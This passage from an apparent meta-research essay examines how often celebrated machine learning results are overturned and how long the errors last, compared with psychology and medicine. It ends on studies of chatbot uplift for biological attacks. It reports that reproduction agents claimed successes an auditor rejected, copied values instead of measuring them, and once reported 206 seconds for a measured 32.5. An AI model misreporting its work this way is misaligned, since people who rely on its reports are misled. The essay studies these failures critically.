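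The same calculation for McGreivy and Hakim's 76 claims of faster fluid simulation gives an even wider range. They retested ten claims, overturned seven, and found smaller speedups for the other three. If the 14 claims based on fair comparisons are sound, the number overturned could be as low as seven (9%) or as high as 59 (78%), depending on how the remaining 52 would do in a fair test. The ten retested claims weren't a random sample, so their results don't narrow this range.

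Researchers have counted faulty questions and inflated points in language model benchmarks, but not how many claims were overturned. Even when a quarter or more of a benchmark's tasks are broken, as in SWE-Bench Pro, the effect on scores can be much smaller, because errors that raise scores partly cancel out errors that lower them. Contamination added an estimated four to eight points to the leading systems' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Errors of this size often invalidate a claim that one company's model leads another's by two points, though a claim that models have improved by 40 points over several years can still hold.

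### A study that would settle the matter

In psychology, researchers have estimated failure rates by choosing studies according to a fixed rule and repeating all of them. *Replication Markets* (2020) suggested extending this approach to AI, including famous systems such as AlphaGo. A study of celebrated machine learning results would start with a list compiled by rule, such as the 100 most-cited empirical papers of each year plus the winners of best-paper awards. Researchers would then draw perhaps 200 papers at random, whether or not they looked suspicious.

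Researchers studying celebrated results would also have to decide in advance which claim in each paper to test and what would count as overturning it, since both are easy to change after seeing a result. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) showed in *RECLAIM* that this is feasible. For 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, they fixed the result to reproduce, the standard for success and a limit on computing time before any attempt began. After reproducing each score, researchers studying celebrated results would also need to look for duplicates and illegitimate features, tune the baselines as much as the new method, and test the model on newly collected data.

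Reproducing 200 papers at 40 hours each would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years for one person working full time. Most of the papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried needed more than 40 hours. AI agents could do part of this work. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) describes an agent that reran calculations from 111 computational physics papers and came within 10% of the published value for 83% of 571 numerical claims. Machine learning papers seem to be harder. The best agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, but no agent reproduced more than 15% when it had to write the code itself. Failed attempts used only 29% of the allowed computing time on average, so many of them probably failed because of the agents' limits and not faults in the papers.

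A sample of 200 papers would be large enough if the team could check every one. If the true rate were 20%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. Missing data and code are a bigger obstacle. Gundersen and colleagues had to drop eight of their 30 papers, and a team that lost the same share would be left with about 147 of 200. If it overturned 29 of those, or 20%, the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 15% to 41%, depending on the 53 papers it couldn't check. Getting the original teams to share their data and code would narrow that range much more than doubling the sample.

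## How long do the errors last, and who finds them?

Without a random sample, we can measure how long an error lasted only if somebody found it. The 15 cases in the table come from earlier sections. Each is one result, one benchmark or one year's batch of papers, and there is little dispute about the flaw. These criteria exclude Google's chip layouts and the EEG study, which people still argue about, and groups of papers spread over several years, such as the neural recommender systems.

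| Result or benchmark | Published | Flaw shown | Lag (years) | Retracted or withdrawn | Who showed it | What they needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2008 | 2014 | 6 | 2015 | Outside academics | Google's estimates, official flu figures |
| CIFAR-100 | 2009 | 2019 | 10 | – | Outside academics | The images |
| SNLI | 2015 | 2018 | 3 | – | Two groups, one including a creator of SNLI | The data |
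| VQA, first version | 2015 | 2016 | 1 | – | A team including some of its creators | The data, new crowd work |
| Civil war prediction | 2016 | 2023 | 7 | – | Computer scientists | Data and code |
| Argument reasoning task | 2017 | 2019 | 2 | – | Outside academics | The data, an open model |
| Suicidal thoughts in brain scans | 2017 | 2021 | 4 | 2023 | Neuroscientists | Data, some of the code |
| Seven defences for image classifiers | 2018 | 2018 | 0 | – | Specialists in attacks | Working copies of the defences |
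| Aftershock network | 2018 | 2019 | 1 | – | Earthquake risk researchers | The data |
| Microbes in tumours | 2020 | 2023 | 3 | 2024 | Genomics researchers | Data and code |
| Informer | 2021 | 2022 | 1 | – | Outside academics | Data and code |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 2025 | 1 | 2026 | Outside researchers | The tasks, each project's full tests |
| Mathematics gains from reinforcement learning | 2025 | 2025 | 0 | – | Outside academics | The open starting model |
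| River-crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* | 2025 | 2025 | 0 | – | One reader | The paper |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | 2026 | 1 | 2026 | A ranking firm and OpenAI | The tasks, models' attempts |

The median detection lag is one year, the mean is 2.7 years, and the lags range from less than a year to ten years. These figures are rough because each lag is a difference between calendar years, which can be off by almost a year, and because some critics had probably raised their objections before the paper used here to date the flaw. The median is also fragile, since replacing one quick case with a slow one would raise it to two years.

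The true lag is almost certainly longer than the table shows, because the table can't include errors that nobody has found. If people find 20% of the remaining flaws each year, about half of all flaws will last more than three years. But a list drawn up two years after publication will include only the 36% found by then, all with lags of two years or less.

Formal correction is slower and often never happens. Only five of the 15 cases have a date in the "retracted or withdrawn" column, with a median of four years after publication. Two of the five are journal retractions, which came after four and six years. In another case, Google stopped publishing its flu estimates, and in the other two, OpenAI stopped recommending a benchmark. The remaining ten results have not been retracted, although *Nature* published the critique of the aftershock study.

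### What speeds up discovery

Outsiders exposed the flaw in 13 of the 15 cases. In the other two, SNLI and VQA, some of the benchmark's creators helped expose it. Almost everyone needed something beyond the paper's text, usually the data. The exception is the river-crossing puzzles, where a reader only had to know that some have no solution.

Open data helps people find errors but isn't enough. Anyone could download CIFAR-100's images for the whole ten years, and a great many people did, but few had a reason to look for duplicates. The defences for image classifiers lasted less than a year because some researchers specialize in breaking other people's defences. Informer's result didn't last long either, because its benchmarks were public and the rival model was so simple that trying it took almost no effort.

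The data and code for the civil war papers were available, but two critiques missed the imputation error. Finding it took people who could recognize leakage and were willing to read through another field's code.

Access to code may be getting worse. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) counted how many papers at five leading conferences had public code from 2021 to 2025. The share fell at all five in 2025. Salunkhe and colleagues sampled 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 33% came with the code, data and trained model needed to check the result. Another 44% came without the trained model, so a critic would have to retrain it, and 13% came without code.

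Reproducing a paper can also be expensive. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the top papers at ICML, another leading conference, at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. Salunkhe and colleagues instead chose the smallest experiment that still supported each paper's main claim, and spent about $12 per attempt. Neither approach works for a commercial language model whose training data are secret and whose training run would cost millions to repeat.

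Publishers differ widely in how readily they retract. Oppenlaender (2026) analysed 46,087 retractions at ten large publishers and found rates from about 4 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computing research, had retracted 354 works, but 98.3% of those retractions related to a single incident. The remaining six or so amount to roughly one for every 100,000 works it has published. The number of works with serious errors is probably much higher.

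### Are errors really surfacing faster?

Critics now seem to debunk claims about language models within months or even days. The table appears at first to support this, since the four cases from 2024 and 2025 have a median lag of half a year, compared with three years for the 11 older ones.

But this comparison is unfair to the older cases. A claim published in 2024 can't yet have a lag of more than two years, because any flaw that takes longer to find hasn't been found yet. Applying the same two-year limit to the older group leaves five cases, with a median lag of one year. The gap shrinks from two and a half years to half a year, which is too small to mean anything when the dates are whole years and the groups have four and five members.

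The same problem can affect larger datasets. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found a median delay of two years between publication and retraction across the sciences. It also found that delays had become much shorter in recent years, and presented this as a sign that scientists were responding faster. If it compared papers by year of publication, some of that decrease would have appeared even if scientists were not responding any faster.

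Errors in some language model claims may still be found sooner. Thousands of people can download an open model and rerun a test the same week, and OpenAI's three faulty mathematics manuscripts lasted only a day. Other problems take longer to document. OpenAI warned of contamination when it released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but didn't publish its evidence until 18 months later.

### Can language models spot the flaws?

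AI tools could shorten the lag by doing the tedious reading that few people volunteer for, and they already help find mistakes in benchmarks. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gave language models the four parts of each task (instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software setup) and asked whether the parts were consistent with each other. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, this revealed 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs written as chemical formulas, but the scoring script searched for the drugs' names.

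Nine experts had helped review those tasks over several rounds without catching the defects. On another benchmark, where experts had independently corrected 24 problems, five models together found 20 of them. Checking that benchmark's 50 tasks cost less than $15. Tu and colleagues still recommend that an expert judge each finding. They don't have a true false-alarm rate, because a complaint that isn't among the experts' corrections may point to a real defect the experts missed.

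In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) tested six language models on a 2021 paper about recognising gestures from a drone. The paper reported about 99% accuracy, but its data came from only six people, and the team had apparently split the data at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and test sets. All six models identified the leakage.

That result is encouraging but proves little. Varga asked the models whether the results were free from leakage and included no sound paper for comparison, so a model that answers "leakage" every time would also have passed.

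*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and added one flaw to a copy of each, typically changing about 2% of the text. A model got credit only if it picked the sounder version in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best models scored 78% to 79% on 1,858 pairs, while an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43% and often changed its answer when the order changed.

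A perfect score may not be possible on this test, because human reviewers judged only about 86% of the pairs to be valid. A flawless judge that had to guess on the rest would score about 90%. But a real reviewer doesn't know in advance that one of two versions contains a flaw. Leakage also made up only 2.8% of the flaws, or about 52 pairs. The models sometimes preferred the flawed version because it was more specific or followed common practice, which is worrying because many of the errors in earlier sections were common practice.

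Other tools compare a paper with its code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues ran an AI agent on 100 randomly chosen papers, 87 of which had code it could retrieve. The agent reported 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers checked 120 of them and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the method in the paper and the method in the code, so they are leads for a critic to follow up, not evidence that the results are false.

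### Agents that rerun the experiments

The success rates of agents that try to reproduce papers vary so much that they need careful reading:

| Project | What the agents attempted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM, September 2026 | One central result from each of 100 papers | 41% at best with code, data and trained model; 15% at best without code |
| ReproBridge, November 2026 | 1,029 results from 36 papers, all with code | 76.4% on average with the original code; 92.6% with repaired code and instructions |

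Much of the difference comes from how the projects chose their tasks. In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), five people first tried to reproduce 1,463 results with the help of coding agents, and the later test kept only the ones they reproduced. *ReproBridge* also used stronger models. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human attempts to compare with, so they can't tell whether a failure in *RECLAIM* came from the agent or the paper.

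The human attempts in ReproBridge may be more informative about errors than the agents' scores. People could not run 17% of the results because of missing files, broken code, restricted access or a lack of computing power. Another 12.5% ran but gave numbers incompatible with the published ones. These 183 results were 15% of the 1,212 that ran. Some of the new numbers may have been better, since the test counted a mismatch in either direction.

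Agents also make mistakes, including false confirmations. In RECLAIM, they claimed 128 successful reproductions, but a separate AI auditor confirmed only 73. They also failed to claim some successes that the auditor accepted. In one round of ReproBridge's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 869 matching numbers from the original code, and the auditor rejected 173 of them for faults such as copying a value instead of measuring it. In another case, an agent measured a running time of 32.5 seconds and reported 206. The auditors missed errors too. When people checked 818 outcomes by hand, they found 39 invalid ones. One AI auditor had caught 31 of these and another had caught 24.

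Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day public event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from the 2026 conference. They fully reproduced 266 papers, and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23% of all the papers checked. They wrongly marked some claims as falsified, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. But several of the original teams confirmed that the critics were right and began making corrections within weeks or months of publication.

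A stricter audit covered the 168 papers that the same conference had selected for talks. Agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts these eight out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, while 机器之心 counts them out of 105 completed reproductions. Either way the share is below 10%, but the causes of failure included missing files, outdated software and, in four papers, reliance on models that are no longer available. In a more serious failure, one paper advertised training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

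### Citations after the correction

There is little data on machine learning papers, partly because journals retract so few of them. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that found a retraction rate of 0.05% for AI and machine learning publications. Some of the retracted papers received up to eight times as many citations after retraction as before. That figure is an extreme case, and a paper retracted soon after publication would get most of its citations afterward anyway.

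For science as a whole, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) sampled 400 retracted papers at random and found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such late citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 total. Of the 24 late citations that the study confirmed by reading them, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, but this sample is too small to support a general rate. Retracted papers also end up in the text used to train language models. The study checked 145 retracted papers in one such collection, and for 115 of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

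Results that critics overturn without a retraction are probably cited even more freely than retracted ones, because nothing on the paper warns the reader. No one appears to have measured this for machine learning, but it happened with the impossible scores on skin lesions.

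## How does the record compare with psychology and medicine?

Projects in psychology and medicine have chosen published results by a fixed rule and checked them against new evidence. The failure rates they found are more trustworthy than any available for machine learning, which has no such projects. But the projects chose different kinds of results and defined failure differently, so their rates are hard to compare.

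### Psychology and the social sciences

The first of these projects to become famous was the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), which repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Psychologists usually judge a result by whether it is *statistically significant*, meaning that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large.

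SCORE, a much larger project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, published its main results in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly selected papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields such as economics, education, psychology and sociology. The teams tested 274 claims from 164 of them, using either new data or existing data that the original researchers had not used. Most replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

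The replications found a significant effect with the same pattern for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%). Some papers contributed several claims, and weighting each paper equally lowers the success rate to 49.3%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. One variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other at a correlation of 0.25, and 1% at 0.10.

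Some of this shrinkage happens because researchers mostly publish significant results. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and many teams each test 100 people. Their results will vary by chance, and only correlations above about 0.20 will be significant. About one team in six will get such a result, and those teams will report an average correlation of 0.25, the same as the median in SCORE's original papers. Luck inflates the score of the best of 20 training runs in the same way. But SCORE's original studies had a median sample of 206, and for that size the calculation gives only 0.18, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

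The success rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest criterion required the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that found a real but much smaller effect counted as a failure. The most lenient combined the old and new data, so a strong original result could outweigh a weak replication.

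SCORE's sample is also less random than it appears, because teams mostly chose studies they had the time, money and expertise to repeat. They completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, or 11%. Nobody knows whether studies that were harder to repeat would have replicated more or less often.

### Famous clinical studies

In medicine, *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 49 celebrated studies of treatments or preventive measures. Each had appeared in a leading journal between 1990 and 2003 and had more than 1,000 citations. Ioannidis searched for later studies of the same questions that were similar in size, larger, or better designed, rather than repeating the original studies.

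Of the 49 studies, 45 claimed that the treatment worked. Later research confirmed 20 of these claims, contradicted seven and found another seven too strong, usually because the benefit was at most half as large, faded with time or applied to fewer patients. No later study was good enough to test the other 11. The share of claims that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 16% (7 of 45), if all 11 were right, to 40% (18 of 45), if all 11 were wrong.

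Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six studies that were not randomised, but only nine of the 39 randomised trials. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in other ways. In 1991, a study that followed 48,470 nurses reported 44% less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. But the nurses had chosen whether to take hormones, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect the heart. In 2002, a randomised trial of 16,608 women found that the hormones raised the risk of heart disease by 29%.

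Six studies are too few for a precise comparison, and two of the five that did badly concerned the same claim, that vitamin E prevents heart disease. Among the randomised trials, those that did badly tended to be smaller, with a median of 624 patients compared with 2,165 for the rest. One trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody called HA-1A could nearly halve deaths from a type of blood poisoning. A trial more than ten times as large found slightly more deaths with the antibody, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

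Ioannidis also checked whether famous studies are less reliable than ordinary ones, a question that remains open in machine learning. He matched each famous study with a less cited one of the same design from the same journal and year. Later research contradicted or weakened 14 of the 45 positive claims in the famous studies (31%) and 10 of the 38 in the less cited ones (26%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

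Famous clinical studies may have become more reliable since then. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) identified 89 newer studies with more than 2,000 citations each. Only 24 had a suitable replication, but 20 of those 24 held up (83%), and the original effects were no larger on average than those in the replications. One possible reason is that many countries now require researchers to register a trial's plan in advance, which makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the data.

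The comparison with the earlier period is rough, partly because the two projects defined success differently. Some of the later "replications" were also pooled analyses that included the famous study. Because 65 of the 89 studies had no suitable replication, the failure rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

Results in other parts of medicine were worse. Da Costa and colleagues cite *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care*, a review in which later studies confirmed 18% of the treatments and contradicted 22%, while 58% had not been retested. The review advises medical societies to consider waiting for a second study before recommending a treatment.

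### Reversed practices and cancer experiments

Researchers have also counted *medical reversals*, in which a trial shows that an established practice is no better than doing less or using an older treatment. *A decade of reversal* (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) reversed it, 138 (38.0%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals.

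Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of medical practice is useless. The rate also depends on the denominator. The same 146 reversals are 11% of the review's 1,344 articles on medical practices, new or old. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals, which is 4% of all 1,542 randomised trials or 13% of the 495 trials of established practices.

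A reversal isn't quite a failed replication either. Doctors may have adopted the practice because it seemed sensible, without any celebrated study behind it.

The closest medical counterpart to SCORE is a study of laboratory cancer research, mostly in cells and mice. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 influential papers. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications. They counted a numerical result as replicated if it met at least three of five criteria. By that standard, 39 of 97 positive effects (40%) replicated, as did 12 of 15 findings of no effect.

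The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only about a quarter of the experiments. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, a companion paper by Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), explains why. For example, the data needed to calculate the original effect sizes were publicly available for only four of the 193. Because most of the experiments were not completed, the 40% could be too high or too low for the original list of papers. The failure rate for neural recommender systems is similarly uncertain because nobody could run some of them.

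### How long the errors lasted

The table gives the detection lag for the seven clinical studies that later research contradicted and for three famous findings from psychology. I dated each challenge by the first major study that went against the claim.

| Claim | Published | Challenged | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones protect women from heart disease (study of nurses) | 1991 | 1998 | 7 |
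| The antibody HA-1A nearly halves deaths from blood poisoning | 1991 | 1994 | 3 |
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease (two studies, one of men and one of women) | 1993 | 2000 | 7 |
| Inhaled nitric oxide helps patients with severe lung failure | 1993 | 2003 | 10 |
| Hormones should protect the heart because they improve cholesterol | 1995 | 1998 | 3 |
| Vitamin E prevents heart attacks (randomised trial) | 1996 | 2000 | 4 |
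| Reminding people of old age makes them walk more slowly | 1996 | 2012 | 16 |
| Self-control runs out with use | 1998 | 2016 | 18 |
| "Power poses" change people's hormones and behaviour | 2010 | 2015 | 5 |

The seven clinical studies have a median lag of seven years. Both hormone lags end at a 1998 trial that included only women who already had heart disease. Ending them at the larger 2002 trial instead would lengthen them to 11 and 7 years, but the median would stay the same. The ten-year lag for nitric oxide is probably too long, because it ends at a review of five trials, some of which must have appeared earlier.

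In one psychology study, people who had unknowingly been reminded of old age walked away from the laboratory more slowly. In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the study with more people and automatic timing and found no effect. They then led half of their experimenters to expect slower walking and half to expect the opposite. The effect returned only with experimenters who expected it. Much like a dataset artifact, their expectations produced a regular pattern for a reason other than the one claimed.

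Psychologists have long argued over the self-control finding known as ego depletion. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their analysis of published studies had found a medium-sized effect. Another team then corrected for missing negative results and got an effect close to zero. In 2016, Hagger and Chatzisarantis reported a test of 2,141 people in 23 laboratories, which found no effect.

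Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the tiring task in this test kept only one of the original task's three main features. After another test at several sites, Englert and Bertrams (2021) titled their comment *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (2018) describes about five years of heated debate, so serious doubts began before 2016. Dating the doubts from the start of that debate would cut the lag to about 15 years.

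The dispute over power posing ended with less argument. Dana Carney, one of the three original researchers, recommended publishing the failed 2015 replication and later listed faults in the original study. In a statement posted by Decision Science News, Carney wrote that "the evidence against the existence of power poses is undeniable."

These lags look much longer than the one-year median for the machine learning cases, but some of those cases are too recent to have had a long lag. A fairer comparison uses only results that critics had at least eight years to examine, and only flaws they found within eight years. That leaves eight machine learning cases, with a median lag of 2.5 years, and six of the clinical studies, with a median of 5.5 years. Both samples are small, and the machine learning cases come from a list of known failures, whereas Ioannidis chose studies by a rule.

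Errors may still plausibly surface sooner in machine learning. A critic of an image benchmark can often look for duplicates in files that are already online, while a critic of hormone therapy has to recruit thousands of women and wait for some of them to fall ill. This doesn't explain the delay in psychology, where the walking study was easy to repeat. Psychologists had little to gain from repeating old experiments, and journals were reluctant to publish negative results.

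### Defending a refuted claim

A refutation may take years to change what other researchers write. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined articles that cited the two 1993 studies of vitamin E. Before the large trial contradicted those studies in 2000, 77% of the articles supported the claim. The share was still 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005. Over the same period, the share that rejected the claim rose from 2% to 34%.

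Researchers who still believe a claim are more likely to cite the study behind it, so these figures probably exaggerate the support for vitamin E. Tatsioni and colleagues therefore also sampled 29 articles from 2005 that cited the contradicting trial. Six supported vitamin E, 12 rejected it and 11 took no clear side. Defenders of vitamin E argued that the trials had used the wrong form or dose, treated patients too late, or not made sure that they took the vitamin with fatty food. Some of these objections may be right, but defenders can always raise new objections of this kind.

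The pattern was different for beta-carotene, which an influential 1981 review had proposed as protection against cancer. From 1994 onward, large trials found no benefit and possible harm. Of the 16 articles that cited the review in 2006, 10 still supported the claim. Nine of those 10 offered no defence of it and did not mention any of the contradicting trials.

### Two different meanings of "about half"

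The main figures from all three fields are as follows:

| Evidence | What was sampled | What counts as failure | Failure rate | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies from three journals | The replication has no significant result | 64% | 16 years in three famous cases |
| Social sciences (SCORE), 2026 | 164 papers from a random draw | No significant effect with the same pattern | 51% | Not measured |
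| Famous clinical studies, 1990–2003 | 45 claims that a treatment works | Later research finds no effect, or a much weaker one | 31% | 7 years for the contradicted claims |
| Famous clinical studies, 2004–2018 | 24 studies with a suitable replication | The later result doesn't match | 17% | Not measured |
| Established medical practices, 2001–2010 | 363 articles in one journal | The practice is no better than a lesser one | 40% | Not measured |
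| Laboratory cancer research | 97 positive effects | The replication meets fewer than three of five criteria | 60% | Not measured |
| Applied machine learning | 1,014 papers in 20 reviews | A reviewer finds a pitfall in the method | 55% | 1 year in 15 documented cases |

The 51% from SCORE and the 55% from machine learning measure different things, so they don't show that the two fields are equally unreliable. The SCORE figure is the share of results that failed to appear in other data, whether or not anyone found a flaw. The machine learning figure is the share of papers with a flawed method, including any whose results the flaw didn't change.

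A paper can easily fail a review of its methods and still replicate. In the depression research described earlier, leaving out the brain scan studies with signs of leakage lowered the estimated accuracy only slightly. Those studies would count as failures in a methods review, but some of their results might well hold up if another team tested them on new patients.

A carefully run study can still be wrong by chance. Huded, Rosno and Prasad (2013), in *When Research Evidence is Misleading*, describe an argument by Ioannidis about fields in which only 5 of every 100 hypotheses are true. If such a field tests 1,000 hypotheses and its studies detect 80% of real effects, they will find 40 of the 50 true ones. But about 48 of the 950 false ones will also reach significance, because the threshold allows a 5% error rate. More than half of the significant findings will be false, even if nobody made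 a mistake.

The samples also differ, since SCORE started from a random draw, while the machine learning reviews mostly cover fields where somebody already suspected problems. The 1990–2003 group of famous clinical studies is probably the best match for celebrated machine learning results, because those studies were chosen for their citations and not on suspicion.

### Different mistakes under similar pressures

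*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares the errors researchers make in psychology and machine learning. The team includes both maintainers of Princeton University's list of leakage cases. It finds that researchers in the two fields face similar pressures. Psychologists need a significant result to publish, and machine learning researchers need to beat the best previous score. Both can reach that result by making many small choices after seeing the data.

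In psychology, the typical problem is that researchers try to measure a small effect with few people and unreliable instruments. Flexible analysis makes this worse, because a team can choose which people to exclude, which outcome to report and which variables to adjust for. If there is no real effect and a team tests 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

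SCORE measured how much such choices matter. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, although 74% led to the same conclusion.

Machine learning researchers often have far more data, so luck in sampling is less of a problem. Their errors more often come from a faulty split between training and test data, from data that don't represent the cases they care about, or from comparison with a rival method that nobody tuned. Luck can still matter, though, because some machine learning tests have only 30 questions. The retracted study of suicidal thoughts combined the typical faults of both fields, a small sample and data leakage.

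Hullman and colleagues also argue that many claims in both fields are nearly impossible to refute. A psychologist may predict only that one group will score higher than another, so many different results would count as support. A machine learning paper may report 90% accuracy on a benchmark, and that number stays true however the model performs on other data. It's also hard to draw a comparable new sample, because a benchmark's creators rarely specify what population it represents. The order of the ImageNet models barely changed on new photographs, so Hullman and colleagues go too far when they say, as a general statement, that the original claims no longer held in the rare cases where researchers collected a new sample.

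### Why rerunning the code is not enough

In the SCORE project, researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers, and 74% gave at least approximately the same result, according to the Center for Open Science. The figure was 91% when the original team had shared both data and code. When researchers used different data, only 49% of papers replicated. The two sets of papers weren't the same, but the gap is large enough to show that a successful rerun is weak evidence that a finding is true.

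In machine learning, even a complete replication with new data can miss leakage. Suppose a team collects 300 new recordings to predict premature birth, then adds artificial recordings before splitting the data into training and test sets, as the earlier teams did. It will repeat the leak and get another near-perfect score. To expose the leak, it would have to test the finished model on women whose recordings were not used to build it.

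| Source of the false result | Rerun the code on the same data | Repeat the whole study with new data | Test the finished model on data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in a small sample | Remains | Usually disappears | Usually disappears |
| Leakage between training and test data | Remains | Remains if the team repeats the mistake | Usually disappears |
| Dataset artifact | Remains | Remains if the data come from the same process | Disappears if the new data lack the artifact |
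| Untuned baseline | Remains | Remains | Remains until someone tunes the baseline |

Psychology's usual remedy is to repeat the study with new participants. This works well against luck, the problem in the first row, but less well against the others. Tyner and colleagues warn that in psychology too, an original study and its replication can share a design fault and so lead to the same wrong interpretation. For example, the walking experiment would have replicated every time if all the experimenters had expected it to.

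Machine learning researchers have sometimes run the stricter test in the last column, with widely varying results. When tested at a new hospital, the pneumonia model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, while the fake-news classifiers lost nearly all of theirs on political statements.

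## What happened when dangerous-capability claims were checked?

Dangerous-capability claims are harder to check than most of the claims in earlier sections because researchers can't test them directly. They can't, for example, hand out chatbots and wait to see whether someone builds a biological weapon. Instead, they test something related, such as a written plan or a laboratory exercise, and then have to judge how much the result reveals about the real danger.

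### Early studies of biological weapons

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and reported obtaining a good deal of relevant information. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", but said that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

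No group was limited to a search engine, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added to what was already online. The students had also heard experts discuss biological risks beforehand. Soice and colleagues acknowledged these limits and called their study a "qualitative classroom exercise".

The American research organisation RAND added the missing comparison with internet access alone. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, and experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. All the teams could use the internet, and some could also use one of two chatbots. Teams with the first chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet (p = 0.87), and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The experts thought none of the plans were likely to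 succeed.

RAND's researchers concluded that language models did not increase the risk of such an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this conclusion a possible overstatement. Only four teams used each chatbot. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.7 and 0.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of one point. Some teams also struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features. Partway through, the researchers added a team with long experience of language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. That team was also good at reading scientific papers, so its skill with chatbots may not explain the difference.

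In a larger 2024 study of 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in finding the information needed for a biological threat. The result was not statistically significant. Walsh notes that it would have been without the stricter threshold OpenAI used to allow for testing several outcomes at once, a choice critics disputed. The scoring may also have hidden some differences, since a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones.

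*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed these studies and concluded that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. It added that obtaining information is only an early stage of an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. A year later, RAND published the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide a motivated user. Such examples can show that a model gives relevant guidance, but not how much more it helps people than a search engine would.

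### From written answers to the laboratory

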